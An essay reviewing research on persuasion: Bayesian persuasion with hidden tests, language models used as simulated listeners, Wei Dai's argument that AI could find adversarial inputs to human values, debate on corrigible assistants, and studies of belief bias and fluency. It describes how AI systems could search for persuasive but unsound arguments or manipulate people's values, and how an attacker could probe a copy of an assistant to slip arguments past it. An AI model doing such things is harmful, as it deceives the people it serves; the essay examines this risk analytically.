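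The prosecutor needs to know a lot to do this. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who, unlike the judge, does not know the prior probability of guilt. If he designs the investigation above for a prior of 30 per cent and the true figure is 20, an incriminating result makes guilt only 37 per cent likely, and he never gets a conviction. Philosophical persuaders would find it harder still, since nobody knows how often a given style of argument makes a false conclusion look true. In a LessWrong post also called *Bayesian Persuasion*, an economist considers applying the theory to persuasive AI and doubts that one could usually list the possible states of the world, which the model requires.

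Unlike the prosecutor, most persuaders can hide their results. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models a persuader who can follow one public test with private ones and reveal only the results he likes. If the listener knows the maximum number of tests he could have run, he can prove that he is hiding nothing by running that many uninformative tests and publishing all the results. If she is unsure enough about that maximum, her suspicion can leave him worse off than if he could rule out private tests.

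A persuader has reason to run further tests in private only when he would gain by revealing more after his best public test. The prosecutor in the original example would not gain, because an incriminating result already gets him the conviction. He might if the judge could impose a heavier sentence when she was surer of guilt, since he could then run a conclusive test in private and report it only if it showed guilt. A persuader with a language model can generate hundreds of arguments in private, so listeners have good reason to be suspicious.

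### Simulated listeners

Someone searching for persuasive arguments needs a way to measure which ones persuade people, but doesn't need to know which are sound. In philosophy, this makes it easy to optimise for agreement rather than truth, because people can report whether they agree with a conclusion even when nobody can check whether it is true.

But asking people takes time, since testing 1,000 arguments on 100 readers each requires 100,000 readings. A persuader can save effort by having software predict the readers' reactions. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes a political study with 76,977 participants in which researchers did this. A language model drafted several replies, and a second model, trained as a judge, picked one to send. Other researchers replace the human listener entirely with a language model.

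It is unclear whether these simulated listeners react as people do. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight language models on replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite replies and publicly acknowledge any that change their minds. The researchers matched 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts. Each model played the original poster and judged whether a reply had changed its view.

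The models agreed only slightly with the real posters. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Half the replies had succeeded, so random guessing would have been right half the time, and GPT-5.5 was right about 59 per cent of the time. Agreement was about the same for opinions about values (45 per cent of the posts) as for opinions about facts or policies.

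Some of this may reflect how unpredictable people are. The models knew nothing about a poster beyond the post itself, and even a perfect model of the average reader would be wrong about many individuals. But some of the errors were systematic. Replies that brought in new material did better with people and worse with the models. There were only about 60 purely emotional replies, but they persuaded posters 42 per cent of the time and the models 24 per cent of the time on average. When asked to predict the poster's reaction instead of playing the poster, all eight models became harder to persuade.

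The models also agreed with one another much more than with people. If a persuader tests an argument on several models and they all accept it, their agreement may mainly reflect how similar the models are.

Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, tried to build a better model of how a listener's beliefs change during a conversation. They first had people discuss claims such as "Social media are making people stupid" with GPT-5 and rate their belief after each of its messages. Roughly half the people hardly changed their ratings, while the others changed theirs a lot early on and then went partway back.

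The simulated listener tracks how strongly it believes the claim and a few related ones, such as whether short videos reduce attention span. It breaks each message into points and adjusts the related beliefs according to how relevant and forceful each point is. These adjustments carry over to the main claim through fixed links, and a language model then writes a reply to match. Another language model rated how human the conversations and belief changes looked on a scale from 0 to 100. It gave the simulated listener 81.3, real people 80.0 and an ordinary language model playing a listener 64.7.

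Language models predicted people's reactions on ChangeMyView poorly, so a model is a questionable judge of human likeness. In a more direct comparison with people, which used a single claim, the new listener's average error was 0.143, only slightly lower than the ordinary model's 0.145. Moore and colleagues call this a pilot result.

They also tested a deliberately bad persuader that repeated in every message that the claim was true, or that it was false. On average, this moved the ordinary simulated listener further than GPT-5's arguments did. In one conversation about whether governments should have the right to censor the internet, repetition raised its belief from 3 to 92 per cent, while GPT-5's arguments left it at 3. The belief-tracing listener moved less in response to repetition than to arguments. Ranked alongside five leading language models, the bad persuader came second out of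 six with the ordinary listener and last with the belief-tracing one.

A search that judged success by the ordinary listener's response would therefore produce repetitive arguments. Moore and colleagues warn against optimising persuaders on simulated listeners because an unfaithful simulation can favour the wrong strategies. They also acknowledge that a faithful one could help people manipulate others more effectively. Real listeners are partly protected for now because simulated ones are still crude.

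Other researchers are trying to make simulated listeners more varied. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, instructed or trained language models to follow equations for how people change their minds, including some common errors. One equation raises the prior odds to the power α and the likelihood ratio to the power β, then multiplies them. Bayes' theorem is the case where both powers are 1. A listener with an α of 0.5 and a β of 1 gives too little weight to her prior, so an argument with a likelihood ratio of 5 moves her from 5 per cent to 53 per cent, instead of the 21 per cent given by Bayes' theorem. With an α of 1 and a β of 0.5, she gives too little weight to the argument and reaches only 11 per cent.

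In one study, language models acted as prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's old criminal court. Small models trained on a mixture of listeners shifted beliefs 2.5 to 12 per cent more than those trained only on listeners who updated their beliefs perfectly by Bayes' rule, and the advantage held when the listener was GPT-5-mini. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), a persuader trained on some simulated listeners also did well with others it had not encountered in training. The listeners in both cases were software, not people.

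Messages that fail with a simulated listener can still persuade people. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) compared human persuaders with o3, a language model from OpenAI. People could learn to persuade a simulated rational listener, which responded only to the information it needed, but o3 could not. Both persuaded human listeners far more often than the same messages would have persuaded the simulated one. A search that scored messages by the simulated listener's reactions would have rejected many that worked on people.

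## Whether human judgement has adversarial inputs

A long search for persuasive arguments is dangerous only if persuasive bad arguments exist. Image classifiers, the programs that label pictures, have weaknesses that a search can find. An *adversarial example* is a picture chosen to make a classifier give the wrong label. More generally, an *adversarial input* is any input chosen because it makes a system give a wrong answer. Some AI researchers think that people have adversarial inputs too, and that these include philosophical arguments.

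### How an accurate classifier can be fooled

In the best-known case, a classifier correctly labelled a photograph of a panda with 58 per cent confidence. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy then changed the photograph's pixels by amounts too small to see, and the classifier labelled it a gibbon with 99 per cent confidence. Each pixel's change counted only slightly against "panda", but a photograph has so many pixels that the effects added up.

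Testing a classifier on ordinary inputs may not reveal such weaknesses. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples, describes an experiment in which Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell which of two concentric high-dimensional spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, a point lay on. After training on a million points, the network made no mistakes on 10 million others. Yet the boundary it had learned was in the wrong place along most of its axes, so it would assign some points on one sphere to the other.

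Suppose, in a simplified version, that the network squares each of a point's coordinates, multiplies each square by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the point as on the small sphere if the total is below 1. It classifies every point correctly only if every weight lies between about 0.59 and 1. Now suppose there are 500 dimensions, and half the weights are 0.4 and half are 1.2, so all of them are outside that range. A random point is spread across all the dimensions, so the errors cancel and the weights act like their average, 0.8. The network misclassifies fewer than one in a trillion random points. But a point on the small sphere that lies along an axis with a weight of 1.2 has a total of 1.2, so the network classifies it as on the large sphere. Anyone who knows the weights can find that point immediately.

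### Dai's two problems

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, argued in December 2018 that human values probably have weaknesses similar to those of classifiers. He had previously thought of human failings as something like software bugs, which cause bad behaviour in rare cases. Comparing people with classifiers led him to think that they probably judge sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define region of possible situations, surrounded by many in which they judge badly.

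Dai described two ways in which AI could take people outside that region. One doesn't require anyone to have bad intentions. A helpful AI might give people new powers so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up, or invent entertainments far more addictive than today's video games. In trying to work out what its users most wanted, it could in effect search for adversarial examples to their values. If they asked it for help with a moral question, it might produce an argument that was wrong but extremely persuasive.

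The other problem is deliberate manipulation. If AIs serve different owners, each owner has an incentive to use an AI to change other people's values in the owner's favour. Dai thinks attackers have an advantage because they can easily measure success, by checking whether the target has accepted the new values or started behaving in ways that benefit the attacker. A defender needs an AI that can tell manipulation from useful discussion, and nobody knows how to specify the difference. People could cut off all outside contact, even with other humans, who might be repeating what an AI had told them, but that would also stop them learning anything that might improve their values.

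Engineers usually defend image classifiers by generating adversarial pictures and training the classifier on them with the correct labels. They already know the labels, because a photograph of a panda still shows a panda after an imperceptible change to its pixels. A commenter under *Ironing Out the Squiggles* doubts that this works for judgements about how good a situation is, because two similar situations may not deserve the same verdict. Asking people for every verdict would be slow and expensive, and they might be mistaken in the cases that matter. Arguments raise the same difficulty, since adding the word "not" to a premise can make a sound argument unsound.

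Attackers also face difficulties, which Dai discusses less. Someone with a copy of a classifier can calculate how to change each pixel to mislead it, and can test a million pictures without altering the classifier. Nobody can do that calculation for a person, and someone who has just heard five bad arguments for a view will listen to the sixth differently. The attacker therefore has to practise on other people or on crude simulations of them. This reduces the attacker's advantage for now but doesn't make the defender's job easier.

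Dai also thinks the contest favours people with simple, fixed values. They can tell their AIs to block any message that might change their minds, whereas someone who is morally uncertain wants to hear good arguments, so can't block everything. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, asked why this deserved more attention than other conflicts between powerful AIs. Dai replied that such AIs might be very good at cooperating, which would settle most conflicts, but that the terms would reflect how much power each side had beforehand. In *Alignment Newsletter 38*, Shah (2018) called this plausible but was not confident either way.

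### Whether reasoning protects people

Shah thought Dai's analogy was weaker than it seemed, because people can reason explicitly and should be able to notice adversarial examples. He expected people's quick value judgements to be "horribly wrong" outside familiar environments. But explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very unlike those in which humans evolved, while classifiers fail on pictures almost identical to the ones they trained on.

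Dai answered that explicit reasoning may eventually reach the right conclusions, given enough time and discussion with friendly people. But he said it is often wrong before then, and perhaps only people who are unusually good at it ever get there. He granted that intuition and reasoning check each other, since people feel confused when the two disagree. But he said both can be wrong in the same direction, as when someone wants a conclusion to be true, and a person can be confident enough in one to override the other. He thought the check often works against human manipulators but would probably fail against a more powerful search. Shah agreed, on balance, that persuasive but wrong arguments are probably a kind of adversarial example, though he thought this was less clear than it is for classifiers.

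Neither of them had much direct evidence. People have reasoned successfully about planets and viruses partly because observations corrected them, which seldom happens in philosophy. Also, nobody was choosing the scientific problems to mislead them. Similarly, the network in the sphere experiment made no errors on 10 million points that nobody had chosen to fool it. Dai suggested Nazism, cults and conspiracy theories as examples of humans exploiting other humans. But Nazis and cult leaders also used threats, isolation and group loyalty, so their success is weak evidence of what an argument can do to someone who is free to think about it for a week and ask her friends.

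A commenter called cousin_it, replying to another of Dai's posts, thought Dai had the danger backwards and that instinct is the safety check on reflection. A person might conclude from a grand theory of society that killing a whole class of people would bring about a golden age, yet feel instinctively that killing so many people is wrong. This resembles G. E. Moore's reply, in which a listener rejects a premise because she is more confident that the conclusion is false than that the premise is true.

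Intuition and reasoning can make up for each other's errors if they miss different bad arguments, whichever is more reliable. If each misses one bad argument in ten, independently of the other, only one in a hundred gets past both. That protects people well against bad arguments they meet by chance, but someone who tried 500 bad arguments on a person could expect five to get through. The protection is weaker still if intuition and reasoning tend to miss the same ones. Shah mentioned a similar problem in machines, where adversarial pictures made for one network often fool networks with other designs, so combining several networks mostly doesn't help.

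### What the comparison adds

Paul Christiano, who works on getting AI systems to do what their users intend, agreed that some inputs make people behave badly and that deliberating correctly is much harder than manipulating values. But he asked what the comparison with classifiers added, since the details of the problem and the available solutions seemed quite different for humans. Dai replied that the comparison had changed his estimate of how common the failures are, and therefore how far he would trust human judgement and how hard he expected the problem to be to solve.

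Christiano has a point, because the comparison cannot show how common these failures are in people. The panda picture fooled the classifier because thousands of tiny effects added up, and nobody has shown that moral judgement works similarly. But the sphere experiment supports a more modest version of Dai's claim, that people's good performance on the problems they ordinarily meet is weak evidence of how they would do on problems chosen to fool them.

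Another commenter, CyberByte, questioned whether values could have adversarial inputs. An image classifier is wrong when its label doesn't match what people see in the picture, but unless there is an objective morality, there seems to be nothing to check a person's values against except those values themselves. CyberByte also expected to be indifferent between two completely alien situations rather than to rank them at random. If somebody persuaded CyberByte to rank them, the argument would probably have changed CyberByte's factual beliefs rather than values.

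Dai had no formal answer. He said that a value someone learned as a child or can justify philosophically seems less arbitrary than one produced by cosmic rays hitting the brain, and that a value produced by random extrapolation seems more like the cosmic-ray kind. He partly accepted the point about alien situations. He suggested that people apply their values to a mental picture of the world, and that they can't form this picture if a situation is strange enough. An attacker can therefore also target the part of the mind that forms the picture. Dai thought many ineffective charities might work this way, by exploiting people's judgements about how much good they are doing.

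Philosophers have a separate reason for thinking that values can be mistaken. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss arguments that some of our values are untrustworthy because of how natural selection shaped them. A parent's conviction that her own child matters more than a stranger's might be an example, since evolution would have favoured it whether or not it was true. Someone who denies that values can be true or false, as CyberByte seems inclined to, can reject these arguments. But accepting them would mean revising one's values drastically, and a listener who cannot tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one would struggle to judge them. Dale and Saad argue that no method of aligning AI with human values is complete unless it can handle debunking arguments.

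Even if CyberByte's objection is correct, it doesn't apply to most bad philosophical arguments, because accepting a false factual premise or an invalid step is a mistake whatever the truth about ethics.

Another commenter argued that if we can never identify the situations in which our values misfire, we can't solve the problem, and if we can identify them, we are immune. But people often realise later that an argument fooled them, which protects them only if they can wait before acting. By the time they realise, they may already have given their money away.

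### Experiments on perception and choice

Researchers have looked for adversarial inputs in people, mostly with pictures. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed and colleagues (2018) altered pictures so that ten image classifiers would be more likely to mislabel them, for example by taking a cat for a dog. They changed pixels by up to an eighth of the full brightness range, so the changes were often visible. People saw each picture for about 60 to 70 milliseconds and had to choose between two labels. People made more mistakes with these pictures than with control pictures, which had the same pattern of changes added upside down. If a picture showed neither animal, people tended to choose the one the changes favoured.

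Veerabadran and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit. A participant might see two versions of a photograph of a vase, one altered so that classifiers would label it a cat and the other so that they would label it a truck. Asked which looked more like a cat, people chose the cat version more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. The effect was small, and participants did not mistake the vase for a cat.

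Better models of human vision can produce much larger effects. The commenter under *Ironing Out the Squiggles* cites work on "perceptual wormholes" by Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo as evidence that people are not fully robust. The researchers found that small image changes designed with ordinary classifiers hardly affected what people saw, but that changes of the same size often made people see a different kind of object when designed with classifiers trained to resist attack, which respond to images more like people do. If persuasion works similarly, searching for persuasive arguments would be more dangerous with more realistic simulated listeners.

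In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) studied choices instead of pictures. They trained a network to imitate people doing a simple task, trained a second network, the adversary, to steer the imitation, and tested the adversary on real people. In one task, people repeatedly chose between two options, and each choice either paid a reward or did not. The adversary's goal was to get them to choose one target option, but over 100 rounds it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each option. People chose the target option about 70 per cent of the time. The adversary tended to assign rewards to the other option in rounds when people were unlikely to choose it, so they seldom saw those rewards.

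In another task, people had to press a button when they saw one symbol but not when they saw another. The adversary chose the order of the symbols, which increased people's mistakes by nearly a quarter. In a third task, people invested money with the adversary, which chose how much to return. It could steer their investments either to earn more for itself or to divide the money evenly.

None of these experiments tested an argument. A picture of a vase gives no reasons that a viewer could examine and reject, and nobody had to defend their answer or hear a reply to it. The people in Dezfouli's reward task may even have reasoned sensibly from evidence the adversary controlled, since the option they preferred had brought more reward in the rounds they saw. The study shows that an attack developed on simulated people can work on real ones, at least in simple and repetitive tasks. To test Dai's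 claim about arguments, researchers would need to search for arguments with known errors, then show them to new readers along with the best available reply and give those readers time to think.

### The argument from philosophical difficulty

Dai's worry about bad arguments is part of a broader one. Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, claims that a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right. He could think of five ways in which this might happen with advanced AI:

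1. People solve the important problems first and program the answers into the AI.
2. People come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that understanding into the AI.
3. The AI learns to do philosophy from humans or from simulations of them.
4. People agree to halt technological progress before settling space, and spend thousands or millions of years on the problems.
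5. AIs obey their users, and enough users care about philosophy for the AIs to keep them safe until they have solved the problems.

Dai thinks something is likely to go wrong with each of these. Adversarial inputs make the third and fifth in particular harder. An AI that learned philosophy from people might learn to accept whatever persuades them, and an obedient AI would have to protect its users from bad arguments until the problems were solved.

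A commenter called Shmi distrusted any list that claimed to give the only ways something could happen. As an analogy, he cited a mathematical difficulty in quantum theory that led Soviet physicists to reject a whole approach for years. Other physicists found a way around it, and the resulting theory became the most precise in physics, although it is still mathematically inconsistent. Dai replied that he had never called the list complete, and that repeated failure to find an easy solution is some evidence that the problem is hard.

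Another commenter, William_S, suggested that rough answers might be enough for a pretty good future, and that only the best possible future might require exact ones. Dai conceded that there is a significant chance of this but did not want to rely on it. William_S accepted Dai's argument as a reason to put more effort into philosophy, but did not think it showed that a good future requires great philosophical progress. That seems about right, because the five scenarios show how hard it is to guarantee correct answers but do not show how much harm a wrong answer would do.

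### Letting AI systems help with philosophy

Shah was most hopeful about Dai's fifth scenario, which relies on *corrigible* AI, meaning AI that accepts correction and follows human wishes instead of pursuing its own aims. He expected overseers who cared about philosophy to worry about corrupting their own values and to tell the AI to be careful. Dai pointed out that a careful AI would have to ask its overseers about whatever it was unsure of, and those questions might corrupt them. Dai also expected competition to push companies to give users what they ask for, including risky things. Shah replied that the AI could postpone dangerous questions until it and its overseers had worked out how values become corrupted.

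But working that out partly requires philosophy, and the two also disagreed about whether AI would be good at philosophy. Dai argued that engineers can push AI much harder in science and technology, where experiments expose mistakes. Shah thought that AI developed in roughly the way humans were would probably have a similar mix of abilities, and that it could learn from the many philosophical texts on the internet. Dai agreed that this might happen but thought it risky to rely on. He asked how anyone would know whether an AI that seemed to help with philosophy was leading them astray. Shah called the risk a strong argument for Dai's position but remained optimistic.

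One of Shah's reasons for optimism was that, over the past few centuries, philosophical progress seems to have improved the world faster than technology has corrupted people's values. But he immediately recognized that if technology had corrupted our ancestors' values, we would have inherited those values and would approve of them. Anyone who uses their present values to judge whether an argument improved them faces the same problem.

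Dai preferred two other approaches. One is to understand philosophical reasoning well enough for an AI to distinguish good arguments from merely persuasive ones. The other is to have the AI follow the values of idealised humans, imagined living in a safe and familiar environment, so that it could later undo any corruption of real humans. Shah would often trust real people, who have to live with the results, over imaginary people reasoning from a distance. He also thought that overseers could develop either approach with help from a corrigible AI. Dai replied that corruption that happened before the AI adopted the new approach might never be undone, which he saw as a reason to start work on it early.

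More recently, a philosopher who now works full-time on AI safety defended corrigible assistants in a discussion with Dai. He thinks developers should, and probably will, build assistants that have no philosophical views they want to act on. Such assistants could set out every position on a question, the most serious objections to each, the replies to those objections, and so on. Human philosophers spend whole careers on a small part of this work and still make mistakes that later philosophers have to check for. On this view, hard philosophical problems do not make AI alignment much more difficult, because people can solve them afterwards with better tools.

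Dai objected that the map grows exponentially. If every claim on it receives five serious replies, the map has 19,531 entries after six rounds, and reading them at ten minutes each would take more than a year and a half full-time. Readers would need a much shorter version, but choosing which branches to follow takes philosophical judgement. Philosophers who have read the same literature already disagree about what it shows. Dai also expects many people to skip the reading and let the AI choose the answer.

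An assistant without philosophical aims would have one less motive to slant the map, but its selection could still be biased. If it kept the branches its users found most convincing, it would be selecting for persuasiveness without trying to persuade anyone. The user would need to know how the assistant chose, as she would with a human adviser. The plan is most promising where the assistant can find invalid steps or false factual premises, since the user can check those herself.

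AI assistants may have adversarial inputs as well. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an exploitable system with good aims would not necessarily be dangerous if it could improve itself until it fixed its weaknesses. But the paper also raises the possibility that even superintelligent systems could never fully fix theirs. They might then keep exploiting one another, hold back for fear of retaliation, or agree to alter themselves so that none would exploit the others. If a person relied on an assistant with such weaknesses to screen arguments, an attacker with a copy of it could test arguments on the copy until one got through.

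## Common errors in judging arguments

A persuader may not need to search long for weaknesses to exploit, because psychologists have already found several ways in which ordinary readers misjudge arguments. Some of these errors are large and appear consistently across studies, while others looked smaller when researchers repeated the experiments.

### Conclusions people already believe

People find it hard to judge an argument's logic separately from its conclusion, a tendency psychologists call *belief bias*. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave 24 students short passages and asked whether a conclusion followed logically, assuming that everything in the passage was true. One of the arguments, in slightly simpler words, was:

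1. No addictive things are cheap.
2. Some cigarettes are cheap.
3. Therefore, some addictive things are not cigarettes.

The conclusion is true but does not follow from the premises. If expensive cigarettes were addictive but cheap ones and everything else were not, both premises would be true, yet every addictive thing would be a cigarette. The premises do imply that some cigarettes are not addictive, because the cheap ones can't be. Students accepted 92 per cent of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, like the one above, but only 46 per cent of valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions.

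Two further experiments gave similar results:

| Percentage of arguments accepted | Experiment 1 (24 students) | Experiment 2 (64 students) | Experiment 3 (32 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 92 | 86 | 91 |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 46 | 62 | 53 |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 92 | 66 | 67 |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 8 | 13 | 6 |

In the second experiment, some students saw only the premises, without the surrounding passage, and were about as biased as the rest. In the third, the instructions stressed that students should answer yes only if the conclusion followed from the passage. Students who accepted a valid but unbelievable conclusion tended to mention both premises when explaining their answer. Those who rejected it were more likely to mention irrelevant information.

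Other researchers have found the same bias. *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias* (Robison and Unsworth, 2016) reports that 157 people were slower and less accurate when logic and belief conflicted. In *Is clinical, musculoskeletal pain associated with poorer logical reasoning?*, people were right 99 per cent of the time when the two agreed and 55 per cent when they conflicted. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports that language models are affected too, so a model asked to check an argument may repeat the reader's mistake.

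A believable conclusion seems mainly to lower people's threshold for accepting an argument. Many psychologists took the pattern in the table to show that people reason better about conclusions they disbelieve, since the gap between acceptance rates for valid and invalid arguments is wider there. But a change in the threshold can also widen the gap. Suppose that valid and invalid arguments each vary in how valid they seem to a reader, following bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and that valid arguments seem 1 point more valid on average. With a low threshold, she might accept 98 per cent of the valid arguments and 84 per cent of the invalid ones. With a higher threshold, she might accept 69 and 31 per cent. The gap grows from 14 points to 38, although she is no better at telling the arguments apart. In *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, Trippas, Kellen and colleagues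 (2018) reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants and found that belief does not generally change how well people tell valid arguments from invalid ones.

On either account, a reader's sense that an argument is valid is less reliable when she already believes the conclusion. In the third experiment, students accepted valid arguments about 1.4 times as often as invalid ones when the conclusion was believable, and about 9 times as often when it wasn't. If half the arguments a student sees are valid, an argument she accepts has about a 58 per cent chance of being valid if its conclusion is believable and a 90 per cent chance if it isn't.

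This gives people some protection from arguments for strange conclusions, but an argument can reach a strange conclusion through steps that sound familiar. For example, someone might argue that people act on their own desires, so they do what they want, so everything they do is selfish. The middle claim is easy to accept, but the last step works only if "what they want" means what they want for themselves. A reader who agrees with each claim may not check whether it follows from the one before.

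### Irrelevant detail and empty sentences

Explanations can seem better when they contain scientific detail that explains nothing. *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Keil and colleagues, 2008) reports a study in which people rated how satisfying they found explanations of psychological findings, from −3 to 3. One of these findings was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that they have trouble taking another person's point of view. The bad one was that they make more mistakes when judging what others know, which only restates the finding. Some explanations added that brain scans had linked the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe.

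Among 81 people with no training in neuroscience, adding neuroscience detail raised the average rating of bad explanations from −0.73 to 0.16 and hardly changed the rating of good ones. It also impressed 22 students on a neuroscience course, but not 48 experts. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, later checked whether people simply prefer longer explanations. They do, but length and neuroscience each independently added about 0.2 points. People still rated good explanations about 0.7 points higher than bad ones. When they compared two explanations, they usually picked the good one unless only the bad one mentioned the brain.

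*Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)* (Bennett and McLaughlin, 2023) combined 60 experiments and found that adding neuroscience to an explanation raised people's ratings of it by an average of 0.25 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the neuroscience gave a higher rating than about 60 per cent of those who didn't. The true effect may be smaller, because some studies that found no effect seem to have gone unpublished. The effect was also weaker when people judged how convincing an explanation was than when they judged how satisfying it was or how well they understood it. Pictures of brains add little or nothing. *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (Michael, Newman and colleagues, 2013) reports ten experiments, with nearly 2,000 people in total, that tried to replicate a well-known finding that such pictures make claims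 more persuasive. The combined estimate was close to zero.

A case against free will could use the same kind of detail, such as the names of brain regions involved in decisions. If its real premise is that every decision has a physical cause, these names don't strengthen it, though readers may feel they understand it better. They may still not change their minds. *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* reports that neuroscience had only a modest effect on whether people thought someone with an addiction had free will.

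Some sentences impress people without having any clear meaning. Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015), in *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, used sentences such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena", which websites had produced by randomly arranging impressive words into grammatical sentences. People rated how profound each one was, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very"). The same sentences averaged 2.66, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound, in *Misperceiving Bullshit as Profound Is Associated with Favorable Views*. Swedish participants in *Bullshit-sensitivity predicts prosocial behavior* rated how meaningful similar sentences were and gave two of them about 2.6 and 2.7 out of 6.

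People who rated the empty sentences highly also tended to rate other sentences highly, which fits Pennycook and his colleagues' suggestion that some people are too ready to accept statements as true. How nonsense compares with plain speech is less clear. In *Misperceiving Bullshit as Profound*, supposedly mundane sentences scored 3.16, higher than empty ones. But the study's example of a mundane sentence, about a wet person who does not fear the rain, appears in *Culture as a Moderator of Epistemically Suspect Beliefs* as a motivational quotation.

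These experiments measured ratings of isolated sentences, and a reader asked how profound a sentence is may reasonably try to find a meaning in it. Readers have more reason to try when the author has a reputation as a philosopher. In *The Guru Effect* (2010), the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber describes how readers who trust an author can assume that a passage they don't understand is deep. An obscure premise also helps a persuader because nobody can refute it until someone has said what it means.

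### Repetition and ease of reading

Repeating a statement makes it seem more likely to be true. Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino showed this in 1977 by giving students 60 plausible statements on each of three occasions, two weeks apart. Twenty appeared every time. The students' average confidence that these were true rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7 on a seven-point scale, while their ratings of new statements stayed about the same. A meta-analysis by Alice Dechêne and colleagues (2010) put the effect at 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations.

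Most psychologists explain this by *fluency*, the ease with which people take something in. A familiar sentence is easy to read, and people can mistake that ease for a sign that the sentence is true. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz found in 1999 that people were somewhat more likely to judge statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" to be true when the colour of the text stood out clearly from its background.

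An author can make a premise more believable by repeating it several times before the argument depends on it. Repeating a whole argument is riskier. In a 1989 experiment by the psychologists John Cacioppo and Richard Petty, students heard strong or weak arguments for a campus policy either once or three times. Repetition made the strong arguments more persuasive and the weak ones less so, apparently because the students had more chances to think about them.

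### When people weigh the reasons

Petty and Cacioppo built this idea into a general theory, the *elaboration likelihood model*. It predicts that people weigh the content of a message when they are willing and able to think about it. Otherwise they rely more on cues, such as who is speaking or how many arguments there are.

In their best-known test, published with Rachel Goldman in 1981, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo had students listen to a proposal that undergraduates should have to pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. Some students believed the exam might begin the following year and affect them, and others believed it was ten years away. They heard either strong arguments, such as that scores had improved at universities with such exams, or weak ones, such as that a friend of the writer had taken one and now had a prestigious job. The proposal supposedly came from either a commission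 led by a Princeton professor or a high-school class. The quality of the arguments had more influence on students who thought the exam might affect them, while the source had more influence on the others.

Petty and Cacioppo (1984) then varied the number of arguments for the exam. Students with nothing at stake agreed more after reading nine arguments than after three, even when all nine were weak. Students whom the exam might affect agreed more only when the additional arguments were strong. A language model can turn three weak arguments into nine in seconds, and few readers have anything at stake in an abstract question such as whether numbers exist.

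The theory predicts that people who enjoy thinking should respond more to the quality of arguments, but attempts to replicate this effect have had mixed results. Many Labs 3, a project that repeated well-known experiments across many laboratories, failed to find it in 2016. Andrew Luttrell, Petty and Mengran Xu found it with a revised procedure. Nine laboratories with 1,219 participants then confirmed their result, but the effect accounted for only about half of one per cent of the variation in people's attitudes.

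These experiments are also weak evidence that careful readers recognise good arguments. Petty and Cacioppo chose their strong arguments by testing them on other students and keeping those that mostly produced favourable thoughts. So the experiments show that people who pay attention respond to what other attentive people find convincing. An argument containing a mistake that careful readers generally miss would be counted as strong.

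### Reasons on either side of a common-sense question

People can also be swayed by short, relevant reasons on subjects they know well. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) used 100 everyday questions from two test sets for language models. One was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. For each question, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote one reason why the correct answer was plausible and one why it was implausible, then did the same for a wrong answer. For the answer "bedroom", the reason in favour was that bedrooms are private and quiet, and the reason against was that many people share one.

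Five people rated each answer in each condition from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The average ratings were:

| | No reason given | Reason for | Reason against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social questions, correct answer | 4.11 | 3.84 | 2.72 | 3.36 |
| Social questions, wrong answer | 2.34 | 2.81 | 1.85 | 2.39 |
| General questions, correct answer | 4.35 | 3.91 | 3.28 | 3.70 |
| General questions, wrong answer | 2.41 | 2.86 | 1.96 | 2.24 |

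A reason against a correct answer lowered the answer's rating by more than a point. On the social questions, a wrong answer with a reason for it scored slightly higher than a correct answer with a reason against it. When people saw both reasons, correct answers still scored well above wrong ones, but the gap was smaller than when they saw no reasons. The length of a reason made little difference.

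Giving reasons in favour of correct answers unexpectedly lowered those answers' ratings. Palta and colleagues suggest that people expect a speaker to say no more than necessary, so they take an argument that something obvious is "plausible" to imply that it is *at most* plausible. But the ratings without reasons came from an earlier study, so differences between the two groups of raters could account for some of the drop. The comparison between reasons for and reasons against is more reliable because both sets of ratings came from the new study.

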